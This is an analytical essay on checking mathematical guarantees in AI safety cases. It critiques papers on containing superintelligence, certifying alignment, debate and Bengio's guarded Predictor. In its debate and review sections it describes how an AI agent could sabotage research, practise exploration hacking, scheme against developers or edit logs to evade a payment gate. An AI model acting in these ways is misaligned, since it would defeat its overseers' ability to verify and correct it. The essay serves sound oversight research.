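A related claim is that no alignment technique works on every system. This is false as stated, because an engineer can replace any system with one that does nothing. The claim needs the condition that the system stays useful, so the definition of "useful" is the first thing to check.

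### Containing a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues ask whether people could contain a machine much cleverer than themselves. They imagine a control program that takes the machine's program R and the state of the world D, stops R from running if it would harm people, and lets it run otherwise. The control program therefore has to decide whether R would cause harm. They then describe a program that runs T on I and afterwards calls HarmHumans(). This program has the same structure as the £200 agent, so nobody can write a program that decides for every R and D whether R would cause harm.

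The proof is sound, but it doesn't by itself establish the claim in the paper's title, that a superintelligence cannot be contained. Alfonseca and colleagues reach that conclusion by also assuming that, because a superintelligence and the world are "arbitrarily complex", the machine must be able to simulate any other program and its language must include HarmHumans().

But a machine that can simulate any program may never run the harmful one. The paper quotes Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. By that standard, its assumption about simulation also holds for office workers, and nobody has a procedure that decides in general whether an office worker will harm someone. Companies employ people anyway and limit the harm they could do, for example by not giving most of them access to the company's bank account.

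The goal is also very demanding, because the control program must predict harm perfectly. The payment gate lets the agent run and blocks any payment that would break the limit, without having to predict anything. A gate that blocked HarmHumans() would likewise make every program in the proof harmless, whether or not T ever stopped. Real harm is seldom a single labelled operation, so blocking it is much harder for an agent that gives advice than for one that spends money. But the problem is then defining and blocking harmful actions, which Rice's theorem doesn't rule out.

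Alfonseca and colleagues also wrongly state that anyone who solved the problem would have to simulate the machine. The three-line proof about the gate covers every possible series of payments without running any agent. And they describe Rice's theorem as applying to any non-trivial property of a Turing machine (an idealised computer), leaving out the condition that the property must concern behaviour.

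They consider the obvious reply, to build only programs that people can verify. They say this works for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but that a superintelligence that helped with epidemics or climate change would use a language in which people can write any program, and would take the state of the world as its input. The point about language is weak, because somebody could write the payment gate in such a language and the proof would still hold. The point about usefulness is better, because restricting a system so that people can verify it helps little if the restriction removes whatever made the system worth having. However, this is a prediction about engineering, and the paper's theorem doesn't support it.

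One of their own examples shows how much people can do despite undecidability. A *busy beaver* is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no general method can recognise one. Mathematicians had nevertheless identified the busy beavers for machines with up to four states, even though there are about 25 billion four-state machines.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that nobody can check whether an arbitrary model is aligned. They suggest that engineers instead build models only from a finite set of operations that they have proved to be aligned. Alignment would then come from a system's architecture instead of being added to a finished model. The proposal would also require every model to stop after a finite number of steps.

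Whether this works depends on how the operations combine. An agent that follows the rule "pay at most £60" stays within a daily limit of £100 if it pays once, but can exceed the limit if it pays twice. With the rule "pay only if the day's total stays within £100", it can pay any number of times, because each payment leaves the total within the limit for the next one. A condition that every operation preserves is easy to find for spending, but nobody has found one for human values.

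The stopping rule also doesn't make programs safe. If every program must stop within a million steps, T always stops, and the proof about HarmHumans() no longer works. It is then possible in principle to find out whether a program is safe on a given input, but a program can still do a great deal of harm in a million steps.

### Agarwal's two theorems

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that nobody can certify alignment over an unlimited range of inputs. The second version of the paper, from May 2026, treats an AI system as a function from inputs to outputs, with parameters θ. An alignment objective gives each system a score from 0 to 1, and the system is aligned if it scores at least 1 − δ for some chosen tolerance δ. A checker takes the system and answers "aligned" or "unaligned". It can have three desirable properties:

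sound: it never certifies a misaligned system

complete: it certifies every aligned system

tractable: its running time grows no faster than a power of the system's size

The first theorem is that a sound and complete checker can't be tractable. For feedforward networks, in which information flows only from input to output, Agarwal relies on a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying certain properties is NP-complete. For systems that can carry out any computation, Rice's theorem gives the stronger result that no sound and complete checker exists at all.

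The second theorem is that a sound and tractable checker can't be complete. A tractable checker can try only a limited number of inputs. Some aligned system and some misaligned one will behave identically on all of them, so the checker must give both the same verdict. A sound checker can't certify the misaligned one, so it must reject the aligned one too.

The two theorems have the same logical conclusion, that no checker has all three properties. Agarwal calls this a trilemma and claims that two independent barriers support it.

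Agarwal acknowledges that today's language models can't, strictly speaking, carry out every computation, because their context windows and numerical precision are limited. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't apply to them, which leaves the NP-hardness result.

The paper's first theorem claims that checking any non-trivial alignment property is NP-hard, but Katz and colleagues proved this only for particular properties. Consider the property "the network outputs 1 when all its inputs are 0". It is non-trivial, since some networks have it and others don't, but checking it takes a single run. A second assumption in the paper would exclude this example, but Agarwal says that the first theorem holds without it. The paper also points out that a network can have an enormous number of linear pieces, but that alone doesn't make a question about the network hard. A hundred light switches have more than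 10^30 settings, yet it is easy to see that the room is brightest when they are all on.

The second theorem has a more serious problem, which the paper's own example shows. In the example, a system outputs 1 if its input x is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise, where x and θ lie between 0 and 1. The system is aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 isn't, but they behave differently only when x is between those two numbers. Agarwal claims that no checker, however powerful, can tell them apart without trying an input in that gap. But by the paper's definition the checker receives the system, which is just the number θ, so the checker can compare θ with 0.05.

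So the proof covers only checkers that submit inputs and look at the outputs. Even these can do better than the example suggests. If the checker tries x = 0.05, the output is 1 when θ is below 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so this single test gives the right verdict on every system except the one with θ exactly 0.05. Agarwal uses nine tests, at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and finds that a sound checker would have to reject every aligned system. The paper also gives a general formula, that n tests must miss a range of aligned systems at least 1/(2(n+1)) wide. This has the same weakness, because Agarwal chooses the tests first and then puts the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems where the tests leave the widest gap, while a real checker would know the boundary before choosing its tests.

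The general proof also has a gap. It assumes that, for any finite set of tests, there are two systems that behave identically on the tests but have different alignment scores. It then takes one to be aligned and the other misaligned "without loss of generality". But if the pass mark is 0.95, two systems that score 0.96 and 0.97 are both aligned.

Both faults are easy to repair. The theorem should cover only checkers that test inputs, and it should explicitly assume that an aligned system and a misaligned one can agree on all the tests, which is very plausible for large, flexible networks. The repaired theorem is that no finite set of tests can by itself prove anything about untested inputs. This is true, but it doesn't apply to a checker that reads the network's parameters.

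If P ≠ NP, the first theorem still supports a weaker form of the trilemma, limited to properties that really are NP-hard. The claim of independence is wrong, because if P = NP, a checker that read the parameters could be sound, complete and tractable for the properties that Katz and colleagues studied.

The paper doesn't mention a machine-checked proof. Writing one would probably have exposed both faults, because Lean requires an author to specify what the checker receives as input and to prove any step taken "without loss of generality".

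Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. A fast and sound method could certify at most 49% of the square. This shows only that the method is imprecise, though Agarwal presents it as confirmation of the trilemma. The 32 units divide the square along at most 32 straight lines into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each piece. Its lowest output on a piece is therefore at a corner, and a computer can check all the corners almost instantly. The network was also only 95% accurate, so its output may have been below 0.5 somewhere in the square, in which case the method was right not to certify the whole square.

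The most useful part of the paper covers what developers can still achieve by giving up one property. A developer who gives up speed can use exact solvers on systems of moderate size, such as the controller in a device. One who gives up completeness can certify a limited range of inputs. One who gives up soundness can run tests and report a statistical confidence. Agarwal wants developers to state, with every safety claim, which property they gave up and what the remaining guarantee covers. For example, OpenAI claimed that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. That figure came from an internal set of prompts, so it guarantees nothing about how GPT-4 responds to other prompts.

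This scheme wrongly classifies scoring a system by human feedback as complete. Agarwal's reason is that every system that reaches the required score gets certified. But an aligned system can score badly on an imperfect measure, so the method is neither sound nor complete by the paper's own definition.

### From a theorem to a strategy

Großmann makes three claims about alignment: that it isn't well defined, that it isn't solvable where people can define it, and that solving it wouldn't be enough. Großmann concludes that society should treat AI safety as continuing work. It should invest now in reducing harm and making institutions more resilient instead of waiting for a solution that may never come.

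Agarwal's theorems and Yao's result both support the second claim. Großmann notes that they concern the worst case and don't show that every restricted system is hard to verify. Großmann's summary of Agarwal's second theorem refers to what people can certify from "finite observations", which happens to match the repaired theorem, so the faults in the original proof don't affect it.

Großmann's summary of Alfonseca and colleagues is less accurate. Großmann cites them for the claim that nobody can decide at runtime whether an action will cause harm, to support the heading that monitoring cannot reliably detect harm. But their 2016 text is about predicting a program's whole run before it starts. A monitor that checks each action just before it happens, like the payment gate, solves an easier problem. The heading therefore needs other evidence, and Großmann provides some, including a 2026 proof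 by Ball and colleagues that some language models have harmful prompts which no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones.

Removing these theorems one at a time shows how much the strategy depends on them. Without Yao's result, Agarwal's theorems and several older hardness results still support the second claim. Without any of the results about verification, the claim still has support from the arguments that training rewards imperfect measures of what people want and that rare failures add up. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about ten times a day if people use it ten million times a day. Without the verification results, the claim would weaken from "alignment is not solvable" to "nobody knows how to guarantee it", but the weaker claim is enough to justify investing in resilience now.

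The third claim supports the strategy even if the second is entirely wrong. If individually safe systems can do harm as a group, resilient institutions are useful however good certification becomes. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. In a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues, for example, organisations of several AI agents met business goals more effectively than individual systems but scored worse on ethical criteria. Großmann admits that none of the studies cited for this claim shows that the agents were already aligned. A funder who wants to test the strategy should spend her money on testing this claim, since rechecking Yao's proof wouldn't change her decision.

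If she went further than Großmann does and stopped funding research on verification, she would need the theorems much more. They would have to cover the restricted systems that her applicants propose to verify, but they don't cover those systems.

### The case for changing strategy anyway

The survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy lists more than 40 impossibility results that bear on AI, from voting theory to the limits of machine learning. It sorts them by mechanism into five categories: deduction, intractability, indistinguishability, induction and trade-offs. Rice's theorem is a limit on deduction, for example, and NP-hardness is a form of intractability.

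Their table also records whether anyone has proved each result. Several well-known ones are unproven, including Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. They mark five results as proven but not rigorously, and three of those are their own.

Brcic and Yampolskiy warn that some theorems are too specific or have implicit assumptions that limit their use. One theorem states that people can't precisely and consistently predict what a superhuman AI will do. According to Brcic and Yampolskiy, its proof relies on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence, and the theorem doesn't rule out imperfect predictions that are good enough. Another theorem states that an AI can't give explanations that are both fully accurate and comprehensible. It treats an explanation as a mathematical proof, which few people expect when they ask, for example,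 why a bank turned down their loan.

Even so, the survey argues that impossibility results should guide strategy, because knowing a limit helps researchers direct their effort even when nobody knows what the final solution will look like. It recommends that safety researchers start from the likely limits of AI and work back towards current technology, instead of trying to catch up with the latest system.

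This argument is strongest when combined with the fact that developers train a large network and then test it. Agarwal classifies all current methods of evaluating alignment as statistical, with no proof behind them. The best way around Rice's theorem is to build a program that can be verified, but this helps only developers who do it from early on. Suppose it costs £1m extra to make a system verifiable from the start and £20m to rebuild it afterwards. The early work is worth paying for if there is more than a 5% chance of needing the rebuild. A developer who finds that a finished system can't be checked has also already spent the training budget and wants to sell the product.

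On this view, the theorems are a reason to move funding from tools that check arbitrary finished models to systems designed to be checked, and to gates that limit what a system can do. Brcic and Yampolskiy would also keep humans involved and provide a way to undo what a system has done.

I don't think the theorems alone are enough to make this case, because it also requires that trained networks have no structure a checker could exploit.

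That is an empirical question, and research into how networks work internally may answer it. Brcic and Yampolskiy also go too far when they conclude that the limits of deduction rule out every complete proof of safety, since the payment gate has one. Their better reason is that a proof about a system in the physical world depends on facts about that world, which nobody can prove. They consider probabilistic guarantees attainable, but those depend on such facts too.

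The table sets out what each result should change for a funder or a safety-case reviewer.

| Theorem | What it rules out | Ways round | What it should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | A checker that is right about the behaviour of every program | Allow "don't know"; restrict the programs | Turn down universal checkers, and ask which programs a proposed checker can handle |
| NP-hardness and coNP-completeness | A fast, exact checker for every system in the class, if P ≠ NP | Small systems; easier properties; a tolerance for rare failures | Ask for running times on realistic systems, and whether anyone would search for the bad input |
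| Alfonseca and colleagues | Predicting correctly, for every program, whether it will do harm | Gates on actions; programs built from verified operations; rejecting some harmless programs | Put more money into limiting actions and less into predicting harm |
| Agarwal's second theorem, as repaired | Proving from tests alone that a system is safe on untested inputs | Reading the parameters; certifying a limited range of inputs; statistical confidence | Require safety cases to specify which inputs the tests covered |

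## Checking a guarantee before a safety case relies on it

In a safety case, a theorem supports one step of the argument. Other evidence has to show that its assumptions hold for the real system and that its conclusion is strong enough for the next step. Set out this way, the safety case for the payment gate has five claims:

1. Every payment passes through the gate. (Evidence: the bank's list of everyone and everything that can authorise a payment.)
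2. The gate finishes one request before it starts the next. (Evidence: the code, and a test with simultaneous requests.)
3. The gate on the company's server is the program the mathematician analysed. (Evidence: a record of the installed version.)
4. If claims 1 to 3 are true, no more than £100 leaves the account in a day. (Evidence: the proof.)
5. The company can afford to lose £100 a day. (Evidence: its accounts.)

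Mathematics supports only claim 4, so the reviewer may reasonably spend an hour on the proof and a week finding out who has a company card.

### The debate safety case

Buhl and colleagues do something similar for an agent that does AI research. Developers send it a question, and it works in an offline data centre for, say, 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human work. It returns something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results in a way the developers can't detect.

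Debate training should let people reward good work that they couldn't judge unaided. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and a second looks for flaws and claims that a certain function gives the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes one step, where the function calls a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. A human judge can now decide which system wins the debate and gets the reward by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

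Buhl and colleagues call their argument an "asymptotic guarantee", meaning an argument that a system which performs well enough in training is approximately aligned. It has four main claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
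3. The error rate stays low during deployment, because the developers go on training the agent on the work it does there.
4. At that error rate, the agent can't cause unacceptable harm.

The argument calls for two main proofs, and each supports only part of a claim.

| Claim | What a proof would show | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training reached equilibrium | An equilibrium exists for debaters with realistic computing power | Evidence that training found it |
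| Equilibrium means few errors | Debate gives nearly the same answers as considering every argument and counterargument | Evidence that those answers are true, and that the judges have no large systematic bias |
| The error rate stays low | No proof in the sketch | Evidence that retraining is frequent enough and reaches every copy of the agent |
| The errors are tolerable | No proof in the sketch | An analysis of how the agent could do harm, and how many bad actions it would need |

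The largest gap is in the first claim. An agent could avoid trying certain strategies in training so that the developers never reward them, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. Its reward would level off, and the developers might conclude that it had reached equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues have several ideas for detecting this but don't know how to rule it out. Their diagram has blank evidence boxes for the claim that exploration hacking is the main way training could settle on the wrong equilibrium, which they describe as mostly a hunch, and for the claim that small changes in probabilities wouldn't change the answers. They think nobody can yet make a strong argument this way.

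The fourth claim would need care even with a proven limit on the error rate. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, one action in 1,000 is bad on average, and sabotaging a paper takes five bad actions. If the errors are independent, a run has about a 0.4% chance of containing five or more. But an agent that takes five bad actions in every fifth run, and none in the others, has the same error rate and can sabotage 20% of its papers. Buhl and colleagues worry about an agent that chooses when to misbehave, so the reviewer should use 20% unless she has evidence that the errors don't cluster.

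### Prover-estimator debate

The original debate game has a weakness called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into subclaims so hard that neither side can find the false one. The honest debater may be sure that a flaw exists, but can't win without pointing to it. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the problem emerged naturally in earlier experiments.

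The two debaters have different jobs in the new game. The prover, Alice, breaks her answer into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives each subclaim a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, five of them are false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each one a probability of 50%. For any subclaim Alice picks, Bob's estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, so she gains nothing on average by disputing his estimate. Subclaims that are each only 50% likely to be true don't support her answer, so Bob wins without identifying a false one.

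Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in this game, an honest prover who can break the answer into solvable subclaims in a *stable* way can always win, whatever the estimator does. They also prove that an honest estimator with similar computing power can win on average against a dishonest prover, even if the subclaims are obfuscated.

An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims can't greatly change the probability of its conclusion. Suppose a conclusion needs every subclaim to be true, and all of them are. If Bob gives each a probability of 99%, the conclusion has at least a 90% chance of being true with ten subclaims, but only a 0.004% chance with 1,000 if they are independent. Alice can't easily show that Bob is wrong by one percentage point, so she may lose even though her argument is correct. She can avoid this by giving Bob overlapping evidence, such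 as many tests of the same piece of code, so that no single doubt matters much.

The result about the honest estimator doesn't need stability. If no stable argument exists, the game rejects the prover's answer, and the company gets no answer instead of a false one. This makes stability a much less dangerous assumption than "every payment passes through the gate", because money can get out when that one fails. A lack of stability can still cause trouble indirectly, because if the agent can't answer 40% of the questions its employers ask, somebody will probably suggest using its rejected answers anyway.

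An earlier preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, such as the chance that one subclaim is true given that another is, and this caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. A safety case that relied on the preprint would have needed new evidence as well as the new proof, since an argument that is stable under one definition may not be stable under the other.

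### A theorem for every step of training, and one for the limit

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a system that makes predictions instead of choosing actions. This Predictor receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Training pushes it towards the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that follow from a fixed set of starting beliefs and a fixed body of data. They call the Predictor disinterested because training never rewards a prediction for what happens after somebody acts on it.

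A guardrail checks each of the Predictor's answers before users see it. The Predictor estimates how much releasing the answer would raise the odds of some specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the estimated increase is too large, the guardrail withholds the answer. If the Predictor underestimates harm, the guardrail can let harmful answers through. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of harm by more than a limit the designers have set.

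Their main result, Theorem 5.26, limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Predictor's *loss* measures how far it is from the posterior. They sort all possible Predictors into bands with similar losses, and prove that at every step of training

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the Predictors are random. C is the most that training can multiply the share in any band. Suppose there are two bands, with 1 in a million random Predictors dangerous in the first and 3 in a million in the second, and training multiplies each share by at most 100. After training, at most 1 in 10,000 are dangerous in the first band and 3 in 10,000 in the second. The overall chance that a trained Predictor is dangerous is therefore at most 3 in 10,000, no matter how training divides the Predictors between the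 bands. The proof is the same calculation with letters in place of the numbers.

The theorem is *non-asymptotic*, meaning that it applies at every step, not only after unlimited training. It needs an additional assumption, Requirement 5.23, that a finite C exists. C must also be small for the theorem to be much use. If one random Predictor in a million is dangerous in every band, and training makes all of them dangerous, C is a million and the theorem gives no bound below 100% on the chance of danger. Grete Hermann's complaint about von Neumann partly applies here, since assuming that C is small comes close to assuming that training is safe.

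Bengio and colleagues give two reasons to expect both numbers to be small. Training contains no signal that rewards harm, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident, and serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and to harm 100 users, it must misjudge 100 messages for each. If 1% of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, only one Predictor in 10^20000 makes all 10,000 errors.

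The paper says that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure shows how much independence matters. Suppose one Predictor in 1,000 generally underestimates psychological harm. It could misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason, and R would then be about 1 in 1,000. An appendix notes that dangerous Predictors may no longer be rare if harmful errors lie in directions that many Predictors with similar losses share.

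Bengio and colleagues also answer the objection that a goal-directed process might develop inside the network even though nobody rewarded it. They reply that such a process would still have to produce a coordinated pattern of errors, which the theorem already counts as dangerous. That is correct, but the question then becomes part of C, and the reviewer still needs to know whether training finds such processes more often than a random search among equally accurate Predictors would. Another objection is that a model may contain knowledge that doesn't appear in its outputs, and they accept that their design only partly solves this.

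They admit that nobody can compute C or R directly in practice, and they offer a weaker result to readers who doubt Requirement 5.23. As training continues without end, the guarded system becomes as safe as one that used the posterior itself. This assumes that the Predictor approaches the posterior and that the guardrail would keep the total risk within the limit if it used the posterior.

The second of those assumptions also matters for Theorem 5.26, because if the posterior were dangerous, many of the Predictors closest to it probably would be too. That assumption can fail even when each release looks acceptable on its own. Suppose the guardrail withholds any answer that would add 0.1 or more to the natural logarithm of the odds of harm. A hundred answers that each add 0.09 would all pass. If the increases add up, they multiply the odds by about 8,100, and a one-in-a-million chance of harm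 rises to about 0.8%. The payment gate avoids this problem by keeping a running total. Bengio and colleagues suggest a similar risk budget but leave the details to future work.

### Choosing between a strong theorem and a plausible one

The limit result has the more plausible assumptions, but it would still hold if the Predictor stayed dangerous for the first trillion steps, and no company trains a system forever. Theorem 5.26 covers the step at which the company stops training, but a reviewer can use it only if they believe that C and R are both small.

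The payment gate is a simpler example of this choice. Under one theorem, losses can't exceed £100 a day if every payment passes through the gate. Under another, they can't exceed £600 a day if the only other way to pay is a card with a daily limit of £500. The second theorem has a weaker conclusion, but its assumption is more plausible if people at the company use cards. The reviewer should use the second theorem if the company can afford to lose £600 a day. Otherwise, she should get the card cancelled and use the first.

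The reviewer should decide how strong a conclusion the next step of the safety case needs, then look for the theorem that reaches it from the most believable assumptions. For the Predictor, the limit result is too weak, and nobody can yet check the assumptions of the strong one. A useful compromise would be a theorem that starts from a measured bound on the gap between the Predictor's harm estimates and the posterior's. The posterior usually takes too much computation to calculate, so researchers would have to begin with small problems where they know it. Until somebody proves such a theorem, both results are better reasons to study the design than to deploy it.

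### The review

Someone who didn't write the proof should check it before the rest of the review, which is wasted if the conclusion doesn't follow. Publication is not enough, since OCB2's published security proof turned out to be wrong. The proof of Theorem 5.26 is a few lines of algebra, so it would suit a formal check in Lean.

The limit result is also short, but it has a small gap. The paper says that as the Predictor approaches the posterior, the guarded Predictor approaches the guarded posterior by construction. Suppose the guardrail withholds answers that add 0.1 or more, and that for one question the posterior gives exactly 0.1. The guardrail would withhold that answer if it used the posterior, but a Predictor in training might estimate 0.09, then 0.099, then 0.0999, and the guardrail would release the answer every time. One fix is to choose a threshold that the posterior doesn't exactly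 equal for any question. The gap is unlikely to matter in practice, but a reviewer who finds one like it should ask whether anyone has checked the steps that do matter.

The statement check should begin with ordinary words such as "honest", because papers can define them differently. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers. For Bengio and colleagues, an honest Predictor can be wrong, provided that its answers follow from the evidence and don't serve a goal. Both definitions are reasonable, but suppose a safety case took "the system is honest" from Bengio and colleagues and "honest systems make few errors" from Buhl and colleagues. It would not follow that the system makes few errors, because "honest" means something different in each claim.

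The definition of "dangerous" needs the same attention. Bengio and colleagues judge danger by the posterior's probabilities, not by what happens in the world. If the training data contain no trace of a new hazard, a Predictor that ignores it can count as safe, as they acknowledge. A Predictor that isn't dangerous by this definition can still add some risk. If the designers set the limit at 1 on the log-odds scale, it can raise a harm's probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 2.7 in 10,000.

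In the assumption audit, the reviewer should write down each assumption, the evidence for it, and what happens if it is false. For example, the main results about prover-estimator debate cover yes-or-no questions for which somebody could check a proof of either answer, with occasional help from human judgement. "Does this code pass the test?" is probably such a question, but "Is this a promising line of research?" may not be. Buhl and colleagues point out that research taste can be hard to defend by deduction. If most of the agent's work depends on research taste, the theorem may be correct but cover very little of that work.

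The reviewer also has to compare the system in the proof with the one the company will run. The Predictor in Bengio and colleagues' paper doesn't start from a pre-trained language model, so the theorem wouldn't cover an existing chatbot that a company fine-tuned on their objective, even if the fine-tuning improved it. The theorem also wouldn't cover a Predictor that a company chose by training three, releasing them all, and keeping the one whose users had the best results, because the company would be selecting it for the consequences of its answers. For debate, the proof that an honest estimator can win takes the prover's strategy as fixed and constructs the estimator in response. If the developers train both debaters at once, the reviewer should ask why the result still applies.

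Neither paper justifies deploying an existing system. The details of the debate safety case are hypothetical, and Bengio and colleagues give only a list of requirements for preparing the training data. If a frontier developer's safety case is said to rest on a theorem, a reviewer should therefore check whether the case holds without it. If the tests and the limits on what the system can reach are enough to support the case, she needs to check those.

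An assumption that holds during the review may fail later. For each one that could change, the company needs a warning sign, a person who watches for it, and a response agreed beforehand. For the gate, whenever a payment is missing from the gate's records, the bank could send an alert that suspends the agent. In the debate safety case, training the agent during deployment keeps its error rate low, but Buhl and colleagues note that it could also make the agent more capable, so that sabotage takes fewer bad actions. A company that monitored only the error rate would miss this change.

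Finally, somebody outside the developer should try to disprove the claim itself. For the gate, the company could offer £1,000 to anyone who gets £101 out of a test account in a day, by any method. For debate, Buhl and colleagues suggest holding Alice fixed and training Bob further. If Alice's reward falls a lot, she was probably not at equilibrium. For the Predictor, Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous Predictors within a narrow band of losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would be only weak evidence for it, because random Predictors almost never have losses as low as a trained one's. This makes the most important band the hardest to sample.

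### Recording doubts with Assurance 2.0

The reviewer will finish with a list of doubts and need a way to keep track of them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, to a safety case for the claim that an AI system cannot help with serious cyberattacks.

The method has three stages. First, the developer sets out the argument so that each conclusion follows from the claims below it. Reviewers then look for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt part of the argument, and the developer tries to answer them. Finally, the people responsible for deployment decide whether they can accept the doubts that remain. Barrett and colleagues recommend including outside reviewers whose explicit job is to find flaws.

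Defeaters come in three types, which call for different responses. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that a claim is false, an *undermining* one questions the evidence for it, and an *undercutting* one questions whether the evidence supports the claim. For the claim that every payment passes through the gate, the record might look like this:

| Doubt | Type | Response |
|---|---|---|
| On Monday a payment left the account that the gate never saw | Rebutting | Stop the agent and find out how |
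| The agent can edit the log that shows every payment passing through the gate | Undermining | Use the bank's records instead |
| The log is accurate, but covers only bank transfers | Undercutting | Check card payments and direct debits |

The developer must also decide which doubts to deal with first. Barrett and colleagues propose weighing how much each doubt would reduce confidence, whether it would break the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be justified, and how much work resolving it would take. A doubt about an unlikely error in a proof can therefore take priority over one about a likely error in an appendix that nothing depends on.

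Under Assurance 2.0, the reviewer also considers how much each piece of evidence changes her mind. If she was already 88% sure that nobody had an undeclared card, and an audit makes her 90% sure, the audit has added little, although 90% may look impressive in the report.

### Five assumptions at 90%

Suppose a debate safety case depends on five assumptions, and the reviewer is 90% confident in each:

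- the proof is correct
- training reached equilibrium
- the judges are reliable
- the error rate won't rise during deployment
- the company can tolerate the errors that remain

If the five are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.9^5, or 59%. If she doesn't know how they are related, she can say only that the chance is between 50% and 90%. It is 50% if no two of them ever fail together, because the five 10% chances of failure then add up, and 90% if they always fail together.

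Real assumptions are likely to be in between. Suppose there is an 8% chance that the agent is scheming against its developers in a way that makes the whole argument fail, and otherwise each assumption has about a 2% chance of failing independently. Each assumption is still 90% likely to hold, but the chance that all five hold is now 82%. These figures are the chances that the argument is sound. The system might be safe even if the argument is unsound, a possibility that the formula from Ord and colleagues includes.

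To reach 95% confidence overall with five independent assumptions, the reviewer would need to be about 99% sure of each. Barrett and colleagues found that a fragment of their cyber safety case with only seven components needed 99.3% confidence in each, and they doubt that anyone could justify such confidence in claims about uncertain future events.

Many practitioners distrust these numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the overall figure means little in absolute terms, and recommend using it to compare arguments and decide where to work next. That seems right. An overall figure of 95% doesn't by itself justify approving a system, but the calculation does show that five assumptions at 90% make a weak case, which is easy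 to miss when each one looks fairly safe.

A second argument can also help, as it did for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. Buhl and colleagues hope that several independent arguments could together make a decent safety case even if each has flaws. Suppose a company has two arguments, each 90% likely to be sound, and either would be enough. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is 99%. But if the same 8% chance of a scheming agent would defeat both, that chance is only 92%. Shared causes of failure make backups less reliable than they would be if failures were independent, even though they make a chain of assumptions more reliable. A second argument about how the agent was trained may therefore add less than a gate that limits what the agent can do, whatever its goals.

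## Checking exploratory results and noticing when they are used as evidence

An exploratory result can be useful even if its proof is wrong. It needs a question whose answer would matter, definitions that fit the question, and a plausible next step.

The researcher with the two-step model of hoarding had a good question, since a company would want to know whether its purchasing agents tend to keep money they ought to spend. She also had an obvious next step, giving real agents a budget and watching them. Her definitions were weaker, because her result turned out to be about options rather than money, and a mathematician could have checked every line of her proof without noticing this.

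Suppose a funder is considering a £100,000 project based on an unproved theorem. The project is worth £150,000 on average if the theorem is true, and £75,000 if it is false, because the team would still learn something. If there is a one in eight chance that the theorem is false, a perfect check would save the funder £25,000 one time in eight, or £3,125 on average. Now suppose there is a one in four chance that the question doesn't matter, which would make the project worthless. Finding that out beforehand would save £100,000 one time in four, or £25,000 on average. These numbers are invented, but it will often be worth spending more of the checking budget on whether the question matters than on the proof.

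### Should speculation carry a label?

Mathematicians argued publicly about unproved work in the 1990s, when physicists studying string theory were sending them many brilliant but unproved claims. Jaffe and Quinn, in *Theoretical mathematics* (1993), compared proof to experiment. Physics has theorists who speculate and experimenters who test their ideas, and Jaffe and Quinn thought mathematics might be dividing in the same way. They worried about speculation that readers can't tell apart from proof. They didn't object to open speculation, and pointed out that good conjectures have inspired whole fields.

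They listed four problems with it. Speculation goes wrong without the corrections that proof provides. Other researchers don't know which parts they can rely on. If the person who speculated has already claimed full credit, others have little reason to supply the proof. Students copy the glamorous style without having the background for it.

Jaffe had experienced some of this himself. In 1973 two respected mathematicians, Dobrushin and Minlos, announced a result about phase transitions that he and two colleagues had been trying to prove. Two years later no proof had appeared, so Jaffe's group resumed work and eventually found two proofs. A couple of years after that, Dobrushin and Minlos retracted their announcement. An honest mistake can do less harm. When someone found an error in the 1910 proof of Dehn's lemma, the lemma became an open problem, and people had recognised its importance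 by the time a correct proof arrived in 1957.

Jaffe and Quinn proposed that authors label speculative work by writing "conjecture" instead of "theorem", "predict" instead of "show", and "supporting argument" instead of "proof". Ideally, the title or abstract would also contain a word like "speculative". A label in the title is especially useful because it appears in every citation, so people who never open the paper still see it. They also proposed that a major share of the credit go to whoever later supplied the proof.

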